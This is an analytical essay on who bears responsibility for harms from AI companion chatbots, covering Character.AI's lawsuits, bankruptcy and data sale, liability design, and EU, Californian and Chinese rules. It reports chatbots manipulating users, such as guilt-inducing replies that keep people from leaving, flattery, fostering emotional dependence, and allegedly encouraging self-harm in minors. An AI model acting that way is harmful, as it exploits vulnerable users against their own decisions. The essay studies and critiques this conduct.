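Suppose a 15-year-old talks to an AI companion for three hours every night, stops seeing her friends and falls behind at school. Society may well deserve the blame for letting companies sell such products to children. This is collective responsibility, which here means blame that a whole group shares for something that has already happened. It could justify spending public money on the girl's treatment, but it doesn't give anyone a specific task.

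Collective responsibility can also mean that every member of a group has a duty to act. The developer should build a safer product, the teacher should notice that the girl is tired, and her parents should ask about her evenings. But the teacher may assume the parents know, the parents may assume an app in a mainstream store has passed some kind of check, and the developer may assume parents supervise their children. Each assumption is fairly reasonable, but if everyone relies on them, nobody acts.

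Collective responsibility can also mean a duty to build institutions that act. People in a city pay for a utility that tests their tap water for lead and an inspector who can fine the utility, so they don't each have to test it themselves. Their shared duty is to keep both going. For the girl, the equivalent would be a regulator who can demand the developer's records and a school counsellor with time to see her.

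Only this last meaning leads to enforceable duties. A judge needs to know who holds a duty, what they had to do, by when, and what would prove that they didn't do it. A court could enforce "Every three months, the developer must tell the regulator how many under-18 accounts were active after midnight," but not "Society must protect teenagers from dependence on chatbots." The duty to build the institutions remains unenforceable, since nobody can sue the public for failing to fund a regulator, and voters can only replace the politicians who didn't fund it.

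### Many hands and crumple zones

One objection to sharing responsibility among everyone is that no one ends up bearing it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this objection its best-known form in 1980, as the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole organisation. He wanted to judge each official by their personal contribution. An AI companion involves at least as many people, from the engineers who trained the model to the manager who approved its plea for users to stay.

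Sharing responsibility can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a design flaw will cause losses of 70 units, and the developer could fix it for 20. If the developer must cover the whole loss, it will fix the flaw. If seven parties share the loss equally, the developer loses only 10 by leaving the flaw alone, which is less than the repair would cost. The other six would lose 60 between them, so they would be better off paying for the repair, but a teenager, her mother and her school can't realistically negotiate with a software company.

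In practice, blame is rarely shared evenly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system that others designed and largely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person closest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked.

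People could easily blame a mother for an AI companion's failures. After a tragedy, they will ask why she didn't check her daughter's phone. That may be a fair question, but answering it wouldn't explain why the chatbot kept a child talking at two in the morning.

Some writing on medical AI treats shared responsibility as an advantage. In *How to mitigate the risks of deployment of artificial intelligence in medicine?*, Uygun İlikhan, Özer and colleagues (2024) adopt Rahwan's society-in-the-loop approach and want AI experts, doctors, administrators, insurers, lawyers and patients to develop medical systems together. They write that "risks and responsibilities will also be shared by the network" once this happens.

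Uygun İlikhan and colleagues are right that patients should be involved in design. They cite an American system that used past health spending to decide which patients needed extra care. People with poor access to doctors spend less, so the system underestimated how ill they were. Correcting for this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A patient on the design team might have noticed the mistake early, but that is not in itself a reason for her to share responsibility when a system misses somebody's tumour. The paper also notes that liability is unclear when medical AI causes an accident. Spreading responsibility across a network would make it less clear unless the members agreed beforehand who answers for which failure.

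### Who should have which duty

Five considerations help to assign a duty. It is fair to start with whoever created the risk. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued on grounds of efficiency that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then take every precaution worth taking. The duty-holder also needs enough information to see the harm coming, or it becomes another crumple zone, blamed for something it couldn't prevent. Whoever profits from the product can usually afford the precautions, and would otherwise keep the gains while others bore the harm. Finally, some authority must be able to punish the duty-holder, who could otherwise ignore the duty.

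These considerations can conflict. A parent has to know about a harm before she can prevent it, even if taking away a phone costs her nothing. Character.AI, the companion app, had more than 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which describes a court filing by state attorneys general. If each account belonged to a different child whose parent read the chats for half an hour a week, the reading would take about 55 million hours a year, and the children would lose most of their privacy. The developer can instead run one automated check on every account.

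For an AI companion used by a 15-year-old, the duties might look like this. They are a proposal, although recent laws on companion chatbots already impose some of them.

| Party | Duty | Evidence that the party met it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Check ages reliably, limit designs that foster dependence, respond safely to talk of suicide, and keep usage records | Results from outside testers posing as teenagers; records open to the regulator | Fines, damages, or an order to close the service to minors |
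| App store | Pass on the age it already holds for the account, and remove apps that the regulator has ruled unsafe for minors | Logs of age signals and removals | Fines linked to its income from the app |
| Regulator | Inspect records, test products, and answer serious complaints by a deadline | Published inspections and response times | A court order to act; a legislative inquiry; dismissal of its head |
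| School | Give one trained person the job of spotting dependence and referring pupils for help | A named person and a log of referrals | A critical inspection report; liability only for ignoring a clear warning |
| Clinician | Ask a withdrawn or suicidal teenager about companion use, and act on the answer | Notes in the patient's record | Review by the licensing board; a malpractice claim if the neglect caused harm |
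| Parent | Enter the child's true age, and respond to warnings | No routine checks | Support first; existing child-protection law in cases of serious neglect |
| User | No enforceable duty, though she can report a problem | None needed | No penalty, and no loss of her right to claim damages |

The developer has the longest list of duties because all five considerations apply to it. The app store may know the girl's age from a family account, earns money from the app, and can remove it within a day, although it did not create the companion. Teachers see her every morning but don't see her conversations, so the school's duty covers only what a teacher could notice.

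A developer that relies on a typed birthday has chosen about the weakest age check available. Many teenagers lie about their age, and the developer shouldn't be able to use such a predictable lie as its defence, even if some people find the user's row too lenient as a result. The regulator's row is the least convincing, because a regulator earns nothing from the product and can't go bankrupt, and its officials rarely lose their jobs for being slow. Publishing the regulator's response times would at least let other people complain about delays.

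### Character.AI as a test of liability

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the app had sent their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused those deaths.

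The lawsuits probably made the product safer. After they began, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. Senators and state investigators were also putting pressure on the company, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The states consider the changes inadequate. The ban on open-ended chat applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the restrictions are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

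Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company's finances suggest that the families' lawsuits alone did not cause the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits.

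Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general gave the court nine conditions for any buyer, including age checks that don't rely on a declared birthday, an end to characters posing as doctors or therapists, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract then contained none of the nine conditions.

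In November a newly created company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for Character.AI's app and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They objected mainly because the chats included children's conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the buyer would not have had to delete anyone's data on request, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a press release from Oregon's justice department.

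Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals still need approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

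The company says the buyer will run the app, is not a data broker, and will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. This meets an important part of the states' objection. But the states also say that Character.AI had no adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025, and so probably recorded many children as adults. Unless somebody identifies those accounts before the sale closes, the buyer will get those children's chats along with everyone else's.

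### When the company can't pay

Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer generally gets the business without its old debts, and people with claims against the company must seek payment from the proceeds. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts those debts at more than $50 million. The cash bid and Disney's payment total $44.7 million before lawyers' and bankers' fees. A family that has not yet settled would probably have to share what is left with the other creditors.

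Liability still has some uses at this stage. Claimants can pursue solvent parties. Garcia's suit also named Google and the two founders, and Kentucky, the only state whose attorney general had sued by mid-October, named the founders too. American bankruptcy law pauses most private lawsuits but lets states keep enforcing their safety and consumer laws, although states must also wait with other creditors for any money. The court can attach conditions to the sale, and the buyer will be liable for whatever the chatbots do under its ownership.

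The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens liability long before a company fails. Suppose a company that makes AI companions has assets of $40 million, and its product has a 10 per cent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. A safety measure costing $6 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the measure is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than the $40 million it has, so its expected loss is only $4 million, and it saves $2 million by skipping the measure. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for small start-ups that lose money every month, and Character.AI was one.

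Compulsory insurance would help. A policy that covered the full $100 million would cost at least $10 million a year without the safety measure and far less with it, so the company would save money by being careful. However, the insurer has to be able to check that the measure works, and it needs a rough estimate of how often companions do serious harm, which nobody has. It might also refuse to cover suicide. Many business policies pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, which would not help a family that sues after the company has closed. The law would have to require policies to cover any harm that occurs while they are in force, whenever the claim arrives.

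A levy could pay for harm that insurance doesn't cover. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, so a levy of one dollar per user would have raised over $20 million a year. The United States does something similar for vaccines. A small tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates injured people without their having to prove the manufacturer was at fault. That fund relies on a list of recognised injuries and the time within which each should appear. Nobody could yet write such a list for AI companions, because the evidence that they cause loneliness or delusions is too weak. A flat levy also charges careful and careless companies the same amount per user, so the fund should recover its costs from the responsible company whenever that company can pay.

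Public money is the last resort. Taxpayers shouldn't have to pay damages owed by a company once worth a billion dollars, but they can pay for counselling without waiting for a court to decide who caused what. A regulator could also make each company set aside enough money to delete minors' data and close safely. In Character.AI's case, that money would have paid for a search for the misclassified accounts.

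### Institutions or families

Most of these arrangements need institutions to take the lead. In 2026, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, collected 41 expert essays under the title *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*. The editors grouped these essays because they emphasise institutions, so their agreement isn't a survey result, but several make good arguments. Stefaan Verhulst objects to treating digital well-being as a matter of lifestyle, because this leaves individuals to resist products designed to be hard to resist. Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer, writes that "liability must be traceable rather than dissolved into global supply chains". Joel Christoph wants clear liability for harms and auditable records, so that nobody can use "the model suggested it" as an excuse.

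Other contributors give reasons for doubt. David Krieger spreads responsibility over designers, users, regulators, markets and cultural expectations, which brings back the problem of many hands. He also wants people to demand accountability from institutions, however. Sonia Livingstone points out that underfunded public institutions are themselves adopting AI without enough attention to conflicts of interest or liability. A school that has bought an AI tutor to save on staff, for example, may not be the best judge of whether its pupils rely on chatbots too much. The sociologist Kevin Leicht doesn't believe that American institutions will act.

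The contrary view is that families and users should lead. A mother can tell whether her daughter is lonely or just likes making up stories, but a regulator has to write one rule that covers both cases. Families also disagree about what a good childhood is, and many don't want the state to decide. Giving a government office access to millions of teenagers' chats would also create a privacy risk.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, share part of this view. They want oversight to come from abilities spread throughout society and built up by education at every level, rather than from control concentrated in institutions, though they don't say that families should lead. They think relying on regulation and technical audits is too costly to sustain, because the rules need constant revision while good judgement remains useful as technology changes. But they don't measure whether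 such education works, and they concede that many people use AI too passively to oversee it. Critics also worry that training users becomes a way of blaming them.

Parents have the better claim to decisions that depend on knowing the child or on the family's values, such as whether a 15-year-old may have an AI companion and for how long each evening. The developer should have the duties that depend on seeing what happens across millions of conversations. But parents can't limit use they don't know about, so the developer must at least tell them how long their child spends on the app, without showing them what the child wrote.

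## Setting rules for AI products and their use

A mother whose daughter talks to an AI companion for three hours every night can take the phone away, but she can't change how the chatbot says goodnight. Only the company can do that, and it may not do so unless a rule requires it. Rules for AI products range from requiring a line of text on the screen to banning the product. Lawmakers in Europe, California and China have all required the line of text, which costs little and draws few objections, though the evidence that it works is poor.

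### Disclosure and reminders

Disclosure tells people they are talking to software, so that they confide in it less readily and question its advice more. Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies in the EU to make this disclosure since August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A disclosure rule is worth having because it stops a company from passing off a chatbot as a person, but it does much less to limit the chatbot's influence. CFG cites research showing that people respond socially to human-like systems automatically, even when they know no human is there. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy and told some of them that an AI was the author. Most of that group believed the label, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded the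 other participants.

Reminders repeat the disclosure during a long conversation and may suggest a break. A chat has no set end, so a reminder gives the user a place to stop. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires one at least every three hours for users whom the company knows to be minors, so a company need not show one to a girl who talks to her companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night.

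The nearest good evidence on interruptions comes from phones. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied an app that makes people wait a moment before another app opens and then lets them cancel. The 280 users in the study cancelled 36 per cent of the time. A follow-up experiment found that the delay and the option to cancel both helped, while a message asking people to reflect did not. A break reminder is mostly such a message. The app's users had also chosen to install it, unlike a teenager who gets a pop-up in the middle of a story.

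Reminding distressed users that a chatbot isn't human may do harm. In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed participants AI-written replies and told them that either a human or an AI had written them. Participants found the same replies less supportive when they believed an AI had written them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their one source of comfort isn't human could make them feel more alone. They add that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so the reminder wouldn't discourage them from confiding in it.

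This evidence is indirect, since Rubin's participants were not people in crisis receiving a mandatory pop-up, but it is still a good reason not to show reminders on a fixed schedule. If a user has just written that nobody would miss her, the company should offer her a person to talk to, and it can delay the reminder that she is using software.

### Making the user do some of the work

A chatbot can also ask a pupil for her own attempt, or make her wait, before it shows an answer, in the hope that she will think about the problem while she still has a reason to. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced reliance on an AI's wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and people who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited more than others. The tutor in the Turkish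 experiment avoided harm to learning, though nobody knows how much of that was due to the hints.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points in AI agents, because people don't easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task. The number of these points matters, because users will click carelessly if an agent asks for confirmation forty times an hour. An agent that stops only before it deletes files or spends money has a better chance of getting their attention.

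Chalkidis and Søgaard propose something similar for ordinary chatbots, which they call critical AI feedback. The assistant would occasionally ask the user to check a step, narrow down a request or supply part of the answer. They tried this on DeepSeek V3.2 by adding a short instruction to protect the user's cognitive abilities. When asked for a recipe, the ordinary version gave a long answer at once, while the instructed version first asked questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. Developers could go further and reward this behaviour in training. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe these as toy examples and say that the effects on users still need testing.

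Some evidence supports the idea. Valdemar Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people spotted flawed arguments better when an AI asked them a pointed question than when it explained the flaw. Such questions suit a pupil who has come to learn, but they would soon irritate a father who just wants to feed two hungry children.

They also propose that systems encourage users to disengage. In the soft version, the assistant detects signs of over-reliance, or just tracks the time, and suggests that the user stop. In the hard version, it enforces a quota and shuts down. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect addicted users to ignore the soft version, much as gamblers ignore the warnings in betting advertisements. They point out that companies already cut off free users who have used up their computing allowance, so the technology for a quota exists. Anthropic has let some models end conversations to protect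 the models' own possible welfare, but Chalkidis and Søgaard see no equivalent for users' welfare.

Both proposals conflict with revenue, because questions slow users down and early exits reduce traffic. Chalkidis and Søgaard noticed that assistants now tend to end long answers by offering more, and they interpret this as an attempt to prolong the conversation. The conflict is sharpest where advertising pays for the service, because each extra minute of use gives the company more advertising to sell. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertising in ChatGPT's free tier.

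Under a flat monthly subscription, the conflict is weaker than they suggest. A subscriber who logs off early costs the company less in computing. Character.AI's computing bill in 2025 was nearly twice its revenue, so its heaviest users may well have lost it money. Companies tolerate such losses because heavy users renew and investors like growth. A company that already makes a profit from its subscribers might not object much to a quota.

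Quotas may also fail. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so a real effect on children could have been lost in the total. But children can also get around the limit by borrowing an adult's account.

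### Memory and human-like behaviour

Limits on memory and human-like behaviour are meant to weaken users' attachment. CFG cites studies in which phrases such as "I am here for you" made people trust a model's answers more, with stronger effects in speech than in text. Models also tend to agree more with users they have more information about. A companion chatbot that doesn't store past conversations or say it missed the user should therefore flatter less and feel less like a friend. But the studies mostly measure trust and agreement, and don't show that lonely users would be better off after a month with such a chatbot.

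Forgetting also has drawbacks. If the student chatbot kept no record of a pupil's earlier work, it could not detect that she had stopped trying. Sudden changes can also hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its warm and often flattering model, in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A limit that applies from the first conversation is kinder than one that suddenly changes a companion's personality.

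### Age limits

An age limit requires the company to know which users are children, but not to redesign the chatbot. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) came close to such a limit. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children if the product could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no company can promise that a language model will never say a particular thing.

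Australia has gone furthest with social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for platforms and none for children or parents. By January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. This shows that the companies acted, but it isn't a compliance rate, because one child may have had several accounts and the figure leaves out children the platforms failed to identify. Reporters soon found teenagers who had passed the facial age checks.

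A proper evaluation would ask a representative sample of under-16s what they still use, including services the law doesn't cover. If a 14-year-old lost her Instagram account and spent the time with an AI companion instead, she would count as a success in the platform's figures.

### Banning particular techniques

A regulator can also leave the product on sale but forbid specific practices. This works best where someone has identified the practice and measured its effect, as Julian De Freitas and colleagues did in 2025 for chatbots' replies to users who say goodbye. They examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps and found that in roughly two out of five, the chatbot discouraged the user from leaving, for instance by making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye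 by up to fourteen times.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The more demanding replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. One of the six apps used no such tactics, so a companion app can evidently let people leave. Banning these tactics would take very little away from users, because they had already said they wanted to leave.

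Flattery is harder to ban because a regulator has to say how much praise is too much. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that flattery affects how people judge their own conflicts, but a teacher who tells a nervous pupil that her weak first paragraph is promising may be teaching well.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

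A guilt-inducing farewell probably meets the first conditions of the European ban, since the girl meant to go to sleep and stayed for another twenty minutes. A regulator would struggle to show that twenty minutes did significant harm, so it would have to prove that hundreds of such nights did. That makes the ban hard to apply here, because the evidence that AI companions cause loneliness or dependence is weak.

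Article 5 covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so Chalkidis and Søgaard go too far when they think it misses addiction altogether because companies don't intend it. A company that tested several farewells and kept the one that delayed users longest could also hardly claim that the delay was unintended.

Enforcement is uneven. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since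 August. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Two further bans took effect on 2 December, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains, but they concern sexual imagery rather than dependence.

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists dark patterns and addictive design among the act's targets. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, promised in June to present a proposal before the end of 2026. The proposal would not be binding until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years.

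California has moved faster. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may well include general assistants such as ChatGPT. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. From July 2027, companion chatbots for under-18s must by default turn off memory and push notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

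The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, also requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks, simulating romantic interest in her, claiming to have feelings, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support or praising her excessively. When a company detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between alerting a parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line, at least until it knows of serious self-harm. Lecher omits this choice and writes that the company must alert parents.

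SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Californian laws generally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. In the first half of 2027, companies will apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article. The measures prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other such service. Unlike California's newer law, they also protect adults. Providers may not induce emotional dependency or obstruct a user who wants to leave, and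 they must give users who show signs of dependence a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use.

| Law | Systems covered | Main duty | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems in general, with exemptions such as military use | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | National authorities; fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | Slow, cumulative harm is hard to prove |
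| EU Digital Fairness Act | Digital consumer products | None yet | None yet | Still only planned |
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, and reminders for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Adults get little beyond disclosure; the reminder duty is ending |
| California, SB 1119 | The same chatbots, where under-18s may use them | Time limits, memory off, and measures against listed techniques | Up to $15,000 per affected child; lawsuits for actual harm | Starts in July 2027; each company counts its own two hours |
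| China, Interim Measures | Services for continuing emotional interaction | No induced dependency; no virtual partners for minors | Orders to suspend a service; fines of up to about $30,000 | Small fines and unclear definitions |

A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million in California, whereas China's highest fine is about $30,000. An order to suspend the service in China would worry a company much more than the fine.

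The laws mostly define vulnerability by category. The Chinese legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Interim Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes adding mental condition. CFG similarly criticises protection based on clinical or demographic categories. A healthy 40-year-old man whose wife has just left him fits none of these categories, but he may be at more risk that month than most teenagers.

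### Homework and school bans

These laws do little to prevent the best-documented harm. China's measures exclude learning and education services, California's deal with relationships, and rules against manipulation hardly apply when a pupil asks for a finished essay. Schools have set the rules on homework instead.

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Such a ban is meant to ensure that students practice skills themselves by removing the tool from the classroom. In the Turkish experiment, pupils fell behind while using ordinary ChatGPT in supervised lessons, and a classroom ban would have prevented that.

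Research suggests that restricting phones in class has a modest benefit. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges, where some had to hand in their phones before class. Those students' grades rose by slightly less than a tenth of a standard deviation, with larger gains among weaker students. The result may not carry over to chatbots, which do a particular task for people rather than distract them from every task.

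A school ban also doesn't apply at home. If teachers keep grading essays written there, pupils who obey the ban will compete with those who don't. New York's version seems easier to defend, because younger pupils have more of the basic skills still to learn. A moratorium that includes 17-year-olds also blocks uses that do no known harm, such as model essays for pupils new to the country and tutors that give hints. Banning AI only during particular tasks would keep most of the benefit while blocking fewer of these uses.

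### Who decides what healthy thinking is?

One objection to any rule of this kind is that a government that defines healthy thinking may come to police thought. China's measures partly support this objection. Article 8 forbids companies to induce emotional dependency, but it also forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term officials use for accounts of the past that the Communist Party rejects. An AI companion that discusses Chinese history frankly could therefore break a rule meant in part to protect users from emotional dependency.

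China censored speech long before it worried about AI companions, so the protection of minds did not cause the censorship. The danger is that officials who already inspect chatbots for dependence have the staff and legal powers to inspect them for opinions. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a Fudan University comparison based on the draft measures, 辛 (2026) says that American law lets users decide how a relationship with an AI develops and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law builds social values into the design. SB 1119 has since moved California somewhat closer to the Chinese approach, but only for children.

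The objection also applies to everyday uses of AI, since adults may reasonably prefer convenience to skill. A regulator that requires people to draft each work email before a chatbot may help them is imposing its own idea of a good mind in place of theirs.

Cognitive liberty is the idea that people have a right to self-determination over their own minds. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, who has done much to popularise it, applies it to technologies that read or influence the brain. The right strengthens the case against regulation in one respect, since a person who governs her own mind may neglect it, but it also limits what companies may do. If a chatbot exploits her guilt to keep her talking after she has decided to stop, the company is interfering with her decision, and a rule against that enforces her choice.

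This argument supports limits on manipulation only if manipulation is defined more narrowly than influence. CFG wants to protect people's ability to reach their own thoughts and decisions free of outside influence. Taken literally, that goal would also condemn the influence of teachers, novels and good friends. A workable rule has to name the technique it bans, such as making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, and should apply whatever opinion the chatbot is expressing.

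Companies may also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case. CFG complains that arguments over content draw attention away from design. That is true of notifications and endless scrolling, but the design of a conversation consists largely of words, so lawmakers can't avoid the free-speech question entirely.

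A rule for adults should therefore pass two tests. It must not require an official to judge how well someone thinks. It must also leave informed adults free to do as they like, and restrict only company conduct that deceives them or works against decisions they have made. The tests are looser for children. John Stuart Mill exempted children from his classic argument against paternalism, and schools already decide what children must learn to do unaided. But children have some claim to private thoughts and to information their parents might withhold, and that claim becomes stronger as they get older.

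| Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Survives | Survives |
| Break reminders | Survive if users can switch them off | Survive, with a different response to distress |
| Effort before an answer | Survives only as an option | Survives for schoolwork |
| Memory limits | Survive as a setting the user controls | Survive as a default |
| Limits on human-like behaviour | A ban on claiming to be human survives; a ban on romance doesn't | Survive |
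| Time quotas | Survive only if the user sets them | Survive if parents can adjust them |
| Age limits | Survive if the age check reveals little about adults | Survive for companions; weaker for general assistants |
| Bans on named techniques | Survive | Survive |
| Bans in certain places | Survive for exams and similar tests of skill | Survive in class |

A measure can survive these objections and still not work. Disclosure easily passes both tests for adults but changes little. A ban on manipulative farewells also passes them and has experimental evidence behind it, so for adults it seems the better use of a legislator's time.

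Age limits are awkward because checking children's ages means checking everyone's. SB 1119 lets companies get around this by either relying on an age range from the phone's operating system or app store, or applying the children's protections to all users. The second option spares adults the check but subjects them to a two-hour limit meant for 12-year-olds, so most companies will presumably choose the first.

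Older children are the harder cases. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an accompanying law on addictive social media features because it thought the definition was so broad that the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". A 16-year-old who is afraid to tell his parents that he is gay may have similar reasons to want a chatbot. SB 1119 partly allows for this by letting companion chatbots give children information about abuse and bullying, and by not requiring a company to alert a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. But a teenager whose account has no linked parent cannot change the default limits, even at 17.

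The two-hint rule, which requires the student chatbot to give two hints before an answer, passes the tests for a 14-year-old because a school that assigns an essay may decide how pupils write it. The rule would fail for a 30-year-old writing a cover letter. Even for the 14-year-old, nobody has shown that the hints themselves protect learning. A school district should therefore adopt the rule as a setting that teachers can change, and a national legislature should wait for that evidence.

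## Training the public to recognise manipulation and keep their skills

A school can apply a two-hint rule to the chatbot it provides, but a pupil can open a different one on her phone at home. Most of the legal protections for children end when she turns 18, and from then on she depends a good deal on her own judgement. Žnidarič and colleagues, in their one sentence on society-in-the-loop, call for widespread training in recognising manipulative design, but she would need to learn more than that.

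Suppose a student asks a chatbot to help her choose a university course. It tells her that her instincts are excellent and that she shouldn't rush off yet, and she needs to notice that it is flattering her and trying to keep her in the conversation. It also says, in a neutral tone, that 95 per cent of the course's graduates find work, which is wrong. Recognising manipulation won't help her catch this error, because she has to check another source or know something about the subject. The chatbot may also write her application honestly and well, but she will then have lost a chance to practise writing about herself. To avoid that, she has to decide beforehand which tasks to do without it.

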